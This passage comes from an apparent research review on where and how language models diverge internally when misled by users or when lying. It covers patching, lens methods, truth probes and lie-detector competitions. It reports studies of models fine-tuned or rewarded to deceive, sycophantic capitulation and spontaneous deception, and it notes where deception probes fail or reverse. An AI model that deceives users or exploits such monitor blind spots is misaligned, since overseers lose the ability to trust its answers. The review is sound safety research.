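Layers 17, 19 and 23 all come from the logit lens. The steadily growing preference that could explain both the decision score and the KL peak could also produce the onset at layer 17. Suppose the four answer letters are level up to layer 16. From layer 17 to layer 23, the correct letter gains half a logit per layer over each of the others in the honest run, and the user's letter does the same in the misled run. Both leads then shrink slightly. When the lead is $x$, the gap in probability between the user's letter and the correct one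 in the misled run is

$$g(x) = \frac{e^x - 1}{e^x + 3}$$

and the KL divergence between the two runs is $x\,g(x)$.

At layer 17 the gap is already 0.14, well above the 0.03 threshold that Kumarappan and Mujoo use for an onset. The gap passes half its final value at layer 19. The KL divergence is only 0.07 at layer 17 and peaks at 3.11 at layer 23. Wang and colleagues chose layer 19 from their decision scores, not a half-gap rule, so its match with the midpoint here is partly luck. Still, the onset and peak of a single process can easily be six layers apart, with the midpoint between them.

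The position of the peak also depends on the last few layers. Wang and colleagues found that the two runs' decoded distributions converge again at the end of Qwen models but stay apart in Llama models. Picking the maximum could therefore give different depths in the two families even if the user's opinion took effect at the same depth in both.

### Why patching gives earlier layers

Patching can detect the influence of the misleading text before the model has settled on a letter, so it identifies earlier layers than the lens does. The two patching studies differ by about two layers, possibly because they score recovery differently. Suppose the correct letter trails a single rival by 6 logits under pressure and leads it by 6 without pressure, and a patch at layer 12 recovers a tenth of the difference. The recovery is 0.1 on the logit scale that Chen and colleagues use, but the probability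 of the correct letter rises only from 0.002 to 0.008, which Kumarappan and Mujoo could easily have missed. They also averaged over all 400 questions, including those where the peers didn't change the model's answer.

In *Representations in Motion*, the attention heads that matter most for lying are mostly in layers 13 to 15, which fits both patching results. The study's layer 9 result is harder to reconcile with them, because the truth directions start to diverge there but patching the last position has little effect on the answer until about layer 12. The prompts also differ, since the model judges a statement under an instruction to lie instead of choosing among four options. The results for layers 9 and 12 don't conflict, but there is no good evidence that they reflect the same process.

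### The same layer at a different token

Each of these numbers applies to a particular token position, and a classifier fitted at one position can give wrong results at another. Kumarappan and Mujoo found this with their layer-25 classifier, which counts flipped answers. They first fitted it at the opening bracket of the answer, where 16 kinds of pressure flipped between 10 and 99.75 percent of answers. They then removed the forced opening words from the prompt and applied the same classifier at the start of the assistant's reply, where all 16 appeared to flip between 43.5 and 48.5 percent. When they refitted the classifier at the new position and varied the number of peers arguing for the wrong answer from none to four, the flip rate ranged from 8 to 68 percent.

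Jayabahu found an even sharper contrast in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to rivals. A truth probe still worked at the third-to-last token of the prompt, but its readings were reversed at the last token.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its preference can also change from one token to the next. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, trained a tuned lens for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They divided each chain of reasoning into ten equal segments and, at every layer, compared the logit for the model's original answer with the logit for the answer a user or an expert had suggested. In Qwen, the last layer already favoured the suggested answer at the first output token, before any reasoning. That preference could shift in either direction as the reasoning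 continued.

Reasoning before answering about halved how often Llama followed a user's wrong suggestion on questions it had answered correctly without one, from 50.5 percent when it answered directly to 25.1 percent. A divergence layer measured at the first output token may therefore reflect a preference that changes before the final answer.

### An onset that moves while the patching window stays

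The onset also varies with the prompt, even when the model, the lens and the rule stay the same. Kumarappan and Mujoo report onsets ranging from layer 14 for weak arguments from a software tool to layer 27 for a user's blunt assertion on humanities questions. For the same kind of assertion on calculation-heavy science questions, the onset was at layer 16.

Patching didn't show a comparable shift. On 50 of the science questions, 90 percent of the full recovery came within layers 14 to 18, the same window as for peer pressure. The assertion flipped 65.5 percent of answers on the science questions and 44 percent on the humanities questions. When the average includes more flipped answers, the wrong letter can overtake the correct one at a much earlier layer. The eleven-layer difference is probably due to the higher flip rate, and the patching window is a better guide to where the assertion takes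 effect.

The measurements from layer 12 onwards fit a single sequence. The misleading text begins to affect the last position at around layer 12. A letter becomes readable at about layer 17, and the preference for it grows over the next several layers. From layer 18, patching can undo nearly all of the misleading text's effect. This sequence is a reconstruction, however, because none of the four studies took all of these measurements on the same prompts.

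### Layer numbers and fractions of depth

Although models differ in their number of layers, the divergence might come at the same fraction of total depth in each. The table below gives published locations as fractions of total depth. The first four rows come from Halawi and colleagues, the next three from Chen and colleagues, and the last two from Wang and colleagues.

| Measurement | Model | Total layers | Location | Fraction of depth |
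|---|---|---|---|---|
| False examples, half-gap rule | GPT-J | 28 | 13–14 | 0.46–0.50 |
| | Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 9 | 0.28 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 32 | 13–17 | 0.41–0.53 |
| | GPT-NeoX-20B-Instruct | 44 | 10–13 | 0.23–0.30 |
| Choice of a letter, jump in patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 17 | 0.53 |
| | Mistral-7B | 32 | 18 | 0.56 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 28 | 0.67 |
| User's opinion, decision score | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 19 | 0.59 |
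| | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 22 | 0.79 |

Comparisons between models are fair only when they use the same measurement, and even then the layers differ. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are similar in size and depth, but their honest and misled runs diverge about halfway through GPT-J and just over a quarter of the way through Pythia. If the runs diverged at the same fraction of depth in GPT-NeoX-20B-Instruct as in GPT-J, they would do so near layer 21, but the observed range is layers 10 to 13. GPT-J's layer number, 13 or 14, is a much better guess for that model.

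In Gemma-2-9B, the jump in patching comes at layer 28. Llama's layer number, 17, is 11 layers too early. Llama's fraction of depth gives a closer prediction, layer 22, but that is still six layers too early. Finding where the divergence lies in a new model requires measuring it in that model.

The relative depth at which honest and lying runs diverge may also change with model size within a family. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the truth directions of honest and lying runs diverge between about layers 13 and 19, or 0.41 to 0.59 of the depth. Campbell and colleagues' truth probes on LLaMA-2-70b-chat began to fail on lying runs after about layer 23 of 80, or 0.29 of the depth. The methods differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

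Published locations for a single model can be even further apart. Kumarappan and Mujoo give an onset at layer 10 for Gemma-2-9B, whereas Chen and colleagues couldn't read the correct letter from the model until layer 28. The onset rule requires only that the wrong letter lead for three layers in a row. Three named peers flipped 15.2 percent of Gemma's answers, so the wrong letter is unlikely to have kept its average lead through the final layer. The lens may have picked up a letter that the peers repeated, long before the model chose an answer.

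### Where the location does carry over

The peer-pressure result replicates at almost the same layers in Mistral-7B, a separately trained model. Kumarappan and Mujoo patched Mistral on 358 questions and found that recovery rose across layers 14 to 18 and levelled off by layer 19 or 20. At its peak, recovery reached 99.5 percent of the gap. But Mistral, like Llama, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so the agreement can't show whether the location depends on the layer number, the relative depth or some other feature of the shared design.

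Base models and their instruction-tuned versions also agree closely. The table gives the range of onsets across three kinds of pressure and the share of answers that three named peers flipped.

| Model | Onset, base | Onset, tuned | Flipped, base | Flipped, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17–18 | 17 | 75.9% | 75.75% |
| Mistral-7B | 18–20 | 18–19 | 58.2% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 10 | 56.5% | 15.2% |

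The base models had to pass the same confidence screen on fewer questions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Even so, tuning seems to have changed the rates at which Mistral and Gemma gave in, raising one and lowering the other, while the onsets barely changed.

Chen and colleagues found similar continuity at the level of heads. The base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B share seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest answer-retrieval heads. The effects in the two versions correlate at 0.68 across all early heads and 0.96 across all late heads. This agreement shows that tuning leaves the mechanism roughly where it was. But because a tuned model starts from the base model's weights, models trained separately from scratch might still develop the mechanism at different depths.

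A blog post on instructed lying makes the broadest claim of generality, reporting that the three stages seen in Llama-2-7b-chat appear across 15 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families. But the third stage, in which the truth directions turn away from each other, isn't universal. In Qwen-1.8b-chat, which never lied, the directions stayed nearly parallel. Qwen-14b-chat lied most of the time but completed only part of the third stage. Some link between turning and lying is unavoidable, since opposite answers require a partial reversal by the last layer. The post gives layer numbers only for Llama-2-7b-chat, so its evidence supports the claim that the stages occur in the same order across models but doesn't show whether they occur at the same depth.

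Two models could have different average curves simply because one lies more often, so comparisons between models need to take behaviour into account. In *Representations in Motion*, the rotation was noisier in OLMo-3-7B, which followed instructions to lie less reliably than Llama did. Within Llama, the rotation score averaged 1.45 for successful lies and 1.03 for failed ones, although the second average covers only six of the instructions.

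### Models fine-tuned to give wrong answers

The comparisons so far have used the same weights but different prompts for the honest and misled runs. Zolfaghari instead compared two sets of weights for each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters), one "honest" and one "dishonest". The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a small learned correction, $BA$.

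The linear probe that distinguished the two versions first reached a perfect score of 1.000 at layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 2 in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and layer 3 in Gemma-2-9B. The score rose gradually only in Pythia-1.4B, where it peaked at 0.9997 at layer 23.

Changed weights make such an early divergence almost inevitable. With shared weights, the last position can differ only once attention has brought in the misleading text, but two sets of weights can produce different activations from identical text. For an input $r$, the outputs of one corrected matrix in the two versions differ by

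$$(W + B_1A_1)\,r - (W + B_2A_2)\,r = (B_1A_1 - B_2A_2)\,r$$

This difference can appear in the first layer. Even a tiny difference can allow a perfect probe score, because the model's activations contain no random noise to hide it. In Llama, the difference at layer 1 had a length of 0.05, while the activations there had an average length of about 31. When Zolfaghari added strong artificial noise to the dishonest activations, the probe's score fell to 0.61 in Llama's early layers but stayed at 1.0 in its late ones.

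The Fisher ratio, another measure of the same activations, compares the distance between two groups with the spread inside each group. It grew with depth in all five models and reached its highest value, 767, at layer 42, the last layer of Gemma-2-9B. Depending on the measure, the divergence in that model comes at layer 3 or keeps growing until the output.

The early separation may also have little to do with honesty. Zolfaghari trained another pair of adapters (sets of LoRA corrections) on random data that didn't differ in honesty, and a probe could distinguish them starting at layer 1, with scores of at least 0.99. The direction separating this pair was almost perpendicular to the one separating the honest and dishonest versions, with an average cosine below 0.05. Zolfaghari takes this as some evidence that the honesty signal is distinct. The equation suggests a weaker reading. Every pair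 of adapters has its own difference, $B_1A_1 - B_2A_2$, so two unrelated pairs could easily produce perpendicular directions even if neither direction concerned honesty.

Another problem is that the inputs included correct answers in one condition and wrong answers in the other. A probe on the unmodified models could already separate the two, with scores of 0.73 to 0.84. The direction learned after fine-tuning also failed on reworded questions, scoring 0.52 to 0.59, where chance is 0.5.

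Training a model to deceive doesn't necessarily change where a misleading prompt takes effect. Jayabahu compared a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned from rewards to lie to rivals with a version that was only instructed to. Both told allies the truth and lied to rivals on every trial. When Jayabahu patched activations from ally prompts into rival prompts within each version, the answers switched in the same window of layers and equally sharply. The two versions differed only at layer 25, where the patch had more effect on the instructed version (0.355 against 0.100).

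Matching the behaviour seems to have been essential. An earlier comparison on Llama-3.1-8B did not do this, and a patch in the middle of the network switched at least 99 percent of answers in the reward-trained version but only 51 to 61 percent in the instructed one. The Gemma result covers a single model, but it suggests that researchers should compare two prompts within one fine-tuned model to find where the prompt acts, because a comparison between two fine-tuned models mostly locates the first layer that training changed.

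### A test across models and sizes

To settle whether the location of the divergence generalises across models, researchers would have to run one protocol on many models. They would fix the questions, prompts, token position, patching method and rule for picking a layer, and register these choices publicly before looking at any results. They would also need models of at least two sizes from each of several families, to separate the effect of depth from that of training.

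Llama-3.1 would be a convenient family to start with because its 8B and 70B models differ in depth, with 32 and 80 layers. In the 8B model, patching begins to counteract the user's opinion at about layer 12, and the choice of a letter appears at layer 17. If layer numbers carry over, both events should occur at the same layers in the 70B model. If relative depth carries over, they should occur at about layers 30 and 42. If only the order carries over, the opinion should still take effect before the letter appears, but the two events could occur at any depth.

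Such a study would have to analyse flipped questions separately and have enough of them. Three named peers flipped only 8.3 percent of the 384 questions that Kumarappan and Mujoo put to Qwen2.5-7B, which leaves about 32. A study of a more resistant model would need to start with many more questions.

Compute limits a layer-by-layer sweep less than a head-by-head one. Pandey found that patching heads one at a time became impractical at 32 billion parameters and above on the available hardware. Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 heads, so this takes 5,120 patched runs per question. Patching the whole residual stream at one position takes 80, one for each layer. With 300 flipped questions and a relabelled control for each, the full layer sweep would take 48,000 patched runs.

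## Whether the findings carry over to other tasks and other kinds of manipulation

A finding about one misleading prompt can carry over to another in three ways. The honest and misled runs may diverge at the same layer, the same attention heads may be responsible, or the same direction in activation space may separate the two runs. Any one of these can hold without the others. A head's output depends on the tokens it attends to, so the same head can write unrelated vectors in two tasks. Heads in different layers can also write along the same direction.

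The layers where honest and misled computations diverge have been fairly consistent within a single model, across datasets in GPT-J and across several kinds of pressure in Llama-3.1-8B. But if the model determines any answer in those layers, tasks with little else in common would share them too. Checking whether the same attention heads and directions recur is a stricter test of whether the findings carry over.

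### Opinion heads in other formats

Chen and colleagues first identified opinion heads on multiple-choice questions in which the user names a letter, then repeated the search in four other formats. The table shows how well the effects agree across the 544 heads in layers 0 to 16 of Llama-3.1-8B.

| New format | Compared with | Correlation | Shared heads in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form trivia answers | Original | 0.85 | 8 |
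| User names an answer in a second turn | Original | 0.73 | 8 |
| User describes the answer without its words | Original | 0.86 | 8 |
| User only asks "Are you sure?" | Second turn, answer named | 0.27 | 4 |

The first three rows rule out some simple explanations. Trivia questions have no option letters, so the heads can't just be copying a letter. For the described opinions, Chen and colleagues had another language model write a short phrase for each wrong option. They discarded any phrase that shared a content word with that option, so the heads don't need a matching token to copy. The heads also score low on the standard measures for induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text.

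The overlap is more informative than the correlation, because a few heads with large effects can determine a correlation when most of the 544 have almost no effect. Two randomly chosen sets of ten heads would share about 0.2 heads on average.

### Doubt that names no answer

In the last row, the model has answered correctly and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The comparison format replaces the second sentence with "I believe the answer is (B)," which gives the model an answer to adopt. The conversations are otherwise alike, so the extra turn can't explain the drop to 0.27.

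Four shared heads are far more than expected by chance, so the two mechanisms overlap. But some heads have opposite effects in the two formats. Restoring their earlier output helps bring back the correct answer after "Are you sure?" but slightly hinders its return when the user has named an alternative. Linear probes can decode the original correct answer from several of these heads after the pushback, and Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress that answer.

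This is plausible, but the patching score can't distinguish lowering the correct answer's logit from raising the replacement's. Measuring the two logits separately while deleting these heads would show which one the heads change.

### Shared heads that write different directions

In Pandey's study, heads seem to transfer between tasks but directions don't. Besides sycophancy about facts, Pandey measured agreement with opinions on contested questions, which have no factual answer. In five models, some of the top heads for sycophancy and factual lying were also top heads for agreement with opinions. But the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness (absolute cosine below 0.14), while the directions for sycophancy and factual lying had cosines of 0.43 to 0.81.

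The three tasks shared 51 to 1,755 times as many top heads as expected by chance, but the number expected by chance is a small fraction of one head. In a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, 51 times that number would be 4 of the top 15 heads. Zeroing the shared heads had only small and inconsistent effects on opinion agreement.

Some overlap in top-ranked heads is normal between any two tasks, because Pandey ranks heads by how much their output changes and some heads generally have large outputs. Unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment or topic, gave overlaps of 4 to 7 times chance. The overlap between sycophancy and instructed lying was within that range in Gemma-2-2B (5.5) and Gemma-2-9B (7.0), but other models exceeded it, with Qwen3-8B reaching 24.9. Pandey found better evidence of a shared mechanism by patching individual connections between heads in Gemma-2-2B. The effects of these patches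 correlated above 0.97 across sycophancy and both kinds of lying.

### Agreeing with a right user and a wrong one

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's agreement with false claims, such as 18 − 12 = 5, with its agreement with true ones. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model, Qwen3-30B, answers correctly when nobody states an opinion. For each behaviour, they took the mean activation of the examples that show it and subtracted the mean of all the others.

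Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophantic and genuine agreement have distinct representations. In layers 2 to 10, the directions for the two were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat from layer 30 onwards. A third direction, for flattering the user, stayed nearly perpendicular to both. The pattern was similar in four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

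A single agreement signal could produce the same curve, much as a growing answer signal can make truth directions appear to rotate. Suppose agreeing or disagreeing with the user shifts one coordinate of the activation by $G$ or $-G$, and a true or false reply shifts another by $T$ or $-T$. If the four combinations are equally common, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement are proportional to $(G, T)$ and $(G, -T)$. $T$ is then about 7 percent of $G$ when the cosine is 0.99, and about 93 percent when it is 0.07. The agreement signal may therefore stay the same while the truth signal grows.

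The layer numbers aren't directly comparable with those for the helium example either, because Vennemeyer and colleagues read the activations at the end of the sentence, once the reply is part of the text, rather than immediately before the model chooses an answer.

### Rotation without dishonesty

*Representations in Motion* tests for rotation in a task without deception. The model reads a description of a scene and says whether an object is to someone's left or right. In the control version, that person is Alice, whose view the prompt states. In the other version, it is someone else, whose view the model has to work out. The left–right directions in the two versions start out parallel and then rotate away from each other, as the truth directions do when the model lies. Rotation is therefore not a sign of dishonesty, and a monitor that treated it as one would raise false alarms whenever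 a model changed perspective.

The study uses hallucination as a negative control. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and classed the question as known if at least eight were correct and unknown if at least eight were wrong. On unknown questions, true and false statements separated only weakly, and in later layers the activations formed curves, so no single truth direction described them well.

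Unlike the lying experiment, which uses the same statements under two prompts, the hallucination experiment compares two sets of questions. A model that is wrong at least eight times out of ten tends to call true statements false and false ones true, rather than guessing, so some reversal at the last layer is unavoidable, as it is in lying. The more meaningful difference is earlier in the network, where the unknown questions lack the clear separation of true from false that precedes the reversal in a lying run.

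### From an instruction to an incentive

The same study tests whether its trajectory classifier works when nobody tells the model to lie. In one scenario, the model plays a salesperson who wants to maximise commission, and it sometimes deceives the customer and sometimes tells the truth. In a third set of trials, the model is explicitly told to be honest. The classifier again has to tell these three groups apart.

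| Trained on | Tested on instructed lying | Tested on implicit lying |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lying | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Implicit lying | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Chance is about a third, so the classifiers clearly transfer to some extent, but it is less clear that they transfer any information about lying. With groups of equal size, a classifier that recognised only the instruction to be honest and guessed the rest would again score 0.67, which could account for the whole score of 0.68 on implicit lying. Transfer in the other direction could reflect more information about the model's behaviour. Separate scores for each group would show how much of the success comes from distinguishing lies from truthful replies.

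The salesperson scenario also produced a rotation of the truth directions, though the change in the answers alone could account for it.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception in a larger model

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, made a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt describes a scenario, states a relevant fact, and has a user ask about it. In the instructed version, the system prompt tells the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous version, the system prompt only gives the model a reason to deceive, and another language model judges whether the reply is deceptive. On a sample of 120 replies, the judge agreed with a human rater 85 percent of the time about fabrication and 82 percent about omission.

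The table shows how well probes at layer 35 of 80 distinguish honest from deceptive replies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on honest replies and the accuracy on deceptive ones. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive reply above a random honest one.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
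| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transfer better, but the gap between 0.980 and 0.893 exaggerates the asymmetry. Spontaneous deception is harder to detect even for a probe trained on it. Relative to such a probe, the instructed one loses 4.1 points of balanced accuracy, compared with a loss of 2.0 points in the other direction. The asymmetry in AUROC is clearer, with losses of 0.063 and 0.001. One likely reason is that a probe trained on instructed deception can rely on traces of the instruction, which spontaneous cases don't contain. (For steering, Luikham found that the instructed directions transferred better.)

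Probes for the type of deception transferred well from spontaneous to instructed cases, but poorly in the other direction. When trained on spontaneous cases, they correctly classified 100 percent of instructed fabrications and 92 percent of instructed omissions. When trained on instructed cases, they correctly classified only 16.4 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3 percent of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5 percent of honest replies. The low scores may only reflect a bias toward classifying replies as honest. Even so, anyone using a probe trained on instructed cases without recalibrating it would miss most spontaneous deception.

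The directions were moderately similar on the tokens of the reply, with a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Luikham compares these with 0.011, a typical value for two random directions in 8,192 dimensions. That baseline is too low, because activations vary mostly along a small number of directions.

At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008, and a probe trained and tested there on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.530, barely above chance. This is a problem for most studies of misled runs, which compare activations at that position. In the helium example, the next token has to be the answer, but before an open-ended reply there may be almost no sign yet of whether the model will deceive.

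### An early rule for choosing a layer

Researchers have long hoped to find a layer where a truth probe keeps working when the model's output becomes false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, a model given a Bob prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained probes on Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts.

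In the middle layers, the probes usually kept tracking the correct answer. In later layers, they sometimes followed the model's false output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest informative layer, the first layer $\ell$ that satisfies

$$\text{AUROC}(\ell) - 0.5 \ \ge\ 0.95\,\big(\max_k \text{AUROC}(k) - 0.5\big)$$

where both scores come from new examples of the kind used in training. If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule picks the first one that reaches 0.88. At these layers, the best kind of probe recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. It recovered 75 percent when the researchers trained it on easy questions and tested it on hard ones.

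The rule is attractive because it needs no misled runs. However, it assumes that truth becomes readable before the model's upcoming answer does, and that an early truth direction means the same thing in every context. The quirky models also learned their errors through fine-tuning, so the results might not apply to a model misled by a prompt.

### Truth probes and kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on more varied material, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. They used five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But the probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its earlier answer to match that of a user who claims expertise.

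The probes did about as badly on a dataset that begins with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers count true statements in this dataset as lies, because true statements violate the user's request. A probe that responded only to literal truth would score near 0 on these reversed labels, and one that responded only to whether a statement fits the request would score near 1. A score near the middle suggests the probes respond to a mixture of the two, or to neither.

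A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. But their general probe has to rank true statements above false ones in ordinary contexts, and false statements above true ones after the instruction to be dishonest. It therefore detects honesty as the researchers define it for each dataset, rather than literal truth alone. Detecting honesty in this sense may be more useful for a lie detector.

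They also explain why some pairs of datasets transfer better than others. For two probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, they compute

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\ \sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test set. This version of the cosine, named after the statistician Mahalanobis, gives little weight to directions along which the activations barely vary. It accounted for 98 percent of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine.

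This formula also gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test items, which makes the fit less surprising. Probe B separates its own dataset almost perfectly, so probe A can succeed there only if its scores correlate with B's. Training B also requires labelled examples from the new dataset, which a researcher could use to test A directly. The measure still compares directions better than the ordinary cosine, which most studies of rotation use.

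Instruction tuning reduces this kind of transfer. Truth probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the tuned versions. Yet tuning barely changed the onset layers or the strongest heads in the comparisons by Kumarappan and Mujoo and by Chen and colleagues.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

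A direction's meaning can change even between two turns of one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a factuality probe on yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B. They read the activations at the "Yes" or "No" of a supplied answer, which let them test both the right and the wrong answer to each question.

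A probe trained only on plain questions gave reversed results once the user said it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few inverted answers. To correct this, Lampinen and colleagues added such examples to the training data, much as Jayabahu did with rival trials. The new probe worked both with and without the opposite-day prompt.

The probe still reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions on the topic under discussion. In one conversation, a script has the model describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally call itself a god. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8 percent to 0, and the probe began to rate the false answers as more factual than the true ones. Accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99 to 95 percent, and the probe still worked on them. Evidently, a probe that separates truth from the required answer under one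 manipulation doesn't necessarily do so under another.

The change seems to depend on the role the model is playing. In a scripted debate about whether language models are conscious, the probe's readings shifted back and forth as the model took each side. A science-fiction story in the prompt changed the readings much less, even when it contained false claims about the same subject.

These reversals appeared as soon as factuality became readable, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted in later layers, so choosing the earliest informative layer wouldn't prevent them. They were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. Studies of models between these sizes, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, could therefore underestimate the problem in larger models. However, Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations.

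### Separating a lie from a mistake

A probe that works on several kinds of lie may only be detecting wrong answers. *Rift* tries to rule this out with its naive-liar control, which uses two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. One copy is trained to answer correctly unless the prompt contains a trigger word. The other, the naive liar, is trained to give the same wrong answers every time.

The main measure is residual rank. At each layer, the activations for all the tokens of a prompt form a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which describe how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. Then

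$$\text{RR} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

which is high when eight directions aren't enough to describe the prompt. The table gives averages over layers and test questions.

| Model | Honest | Lying on the trigger | Naive liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

The study attributes the difference to a conflict between what the model knows and what it outputs. The control is a good idea, but the comparison has a serious flaw. Only the lying prompts contain the trigger word, so they are longer, and residual rank depends on length. If all the singular values were equal, a nine-token prompt would score 0.11 and a ten-token prompt 0.20, so one extra token would almost double the score, which is close to the reported effect. Prompt length would also explain why the honest model and the naive liar score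 nearly the same. A simple way to test this would be to add a meaningless word to the naive liar's prompts. The naive liar also may not be fully naive, since GPT-2 could have learned the correct answers before fine-tuning.

The study did control for length in a different experiment, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B lied as part of a role-play. Padding the honest prompts reduced the ratio of lying to honest scores from 1.49 to 1.33, so length explained about a third of the excess over 1.

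*Rift* also tests whether linear probes transfer between models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, representing each activation by its similarity to 48 fixed reference prompts. Probes trained on role-play lies in one model and tested on lies from a bluffing game in another, or the reverse, had an average AUROC of 0.82, so the single template for role-play lies can't explain all of the transfer. But when padding was used to control for length in a test with role-play lies, the AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost every pair backwards. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked under the same control. The padding may have disrupted Phi-3, so the result doesn't establish that length was the cause.

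### A competition in lie detection

The broadest test of transfer so far is Aletheia's Quest, a competition in July 2026 in which 19 teams built lie detectors for models of 27 to 120 billion parameters. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families and included versions that the organisers had fine-tuned to lie in different styles. EleutherAI, a research group that led both leaderboards for most of the month, published its methods and results.

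The organisers supplied three linear-probe detectors as baselines, which had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.99 for Qwen, 0.34 to 0.81 for Gemma and 0.48 to 0.49 for Nemotron on the first validation set. On the second, eight of the nine scores were between 0.46 and 0.62. A baseline that only asked another language model to judge the text scored at least 0.95 on the first set and at most 0.61 on the second, so the second set was difficult for every method.

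EleutherAI then tested five fixed probes on 28 datasets, which included factual lies, false denials of knowledge, kept secrets and hidden actions by agents. Every probe worked very well on some datasets but gave significantly reversed readings on at least one. One would expect this if the probes' directions combine truth with some other property of the training examples. The models tested are several times larger than those in most layer-by-layer studies, so the failure isn't limited to small models.

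The group's best detector relied mainly on text. A small language model answered the question itself, listed the claims in the suspect model's reply, and checked them. This method averaged 0.926 on the validation sets, and adding signals from inside the suspect model raised the average to 0.945. Most of the lies were false statements about the world, which favours a method that checks facts.

In a separate test, Gemma 3 27B gave the same reply to 120 trivia questions, that it didn't know the answer. This was false for half of them. Judges could partly distinguish the false denials from the true ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have inferred what Gemma knew from what they knew themselves, which would not help detect a lie about something only the suspect model knows. EleutherAI's final detector used its one linear probe only when the conversation included tool use and the judge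 had found no factual claim to check.

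## Whether the point of divergence is the right place to intervene

Researchers who locate the divergence usually hope to correct false answers, not just detect them as a lie detector does. If they know where the user's "I believe the answer is (B)" first affects the model's computation on the helium question, a small change there might restore the answer (D) without changing anything else.

To test such a repair fairly, researchers should count how many correct answers it restores, since the model may only switch from one wrong answer, (B), to another, (A) or (C). They should also measure how much the repair harms answers to ordinary questions, including those where the user's opinion is right and the model needs it. They should repeat the change at random heads or along random directions of the same size to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. Finally, they should test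 the repair on a kind of misleading prompt that was not used to design it.

### Stopping before the late layers

In 2023, Halawi and colleagues tried the simplest repair, which was to remove the layers after the critical ones and decode the label from the remaining layers. If false examples take effect only after the critical layers, the model should do better without the later ones.

| Model | Layers kept | False labels: full → shortened | Correct labels: full → shortened |
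|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% → 47.7% | 65.5% → 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% → 44.6% | 54.2% → 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% → 46.1% | 61.7% → 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain in GPT-NeoX could be noise. The gain in GPT-J is real, but false labels had lowered that model's score by 28 points, and the shortened version recovers only 10 of them. If the 1.5-point loss under correct labels is also real, removing the layers raises the average score only when more than about 13 percent of prompts contain rotated labels. These tasks also require only a one-word label, and the last 12 layers may matter much more when GPT-J has to write a paragraph.

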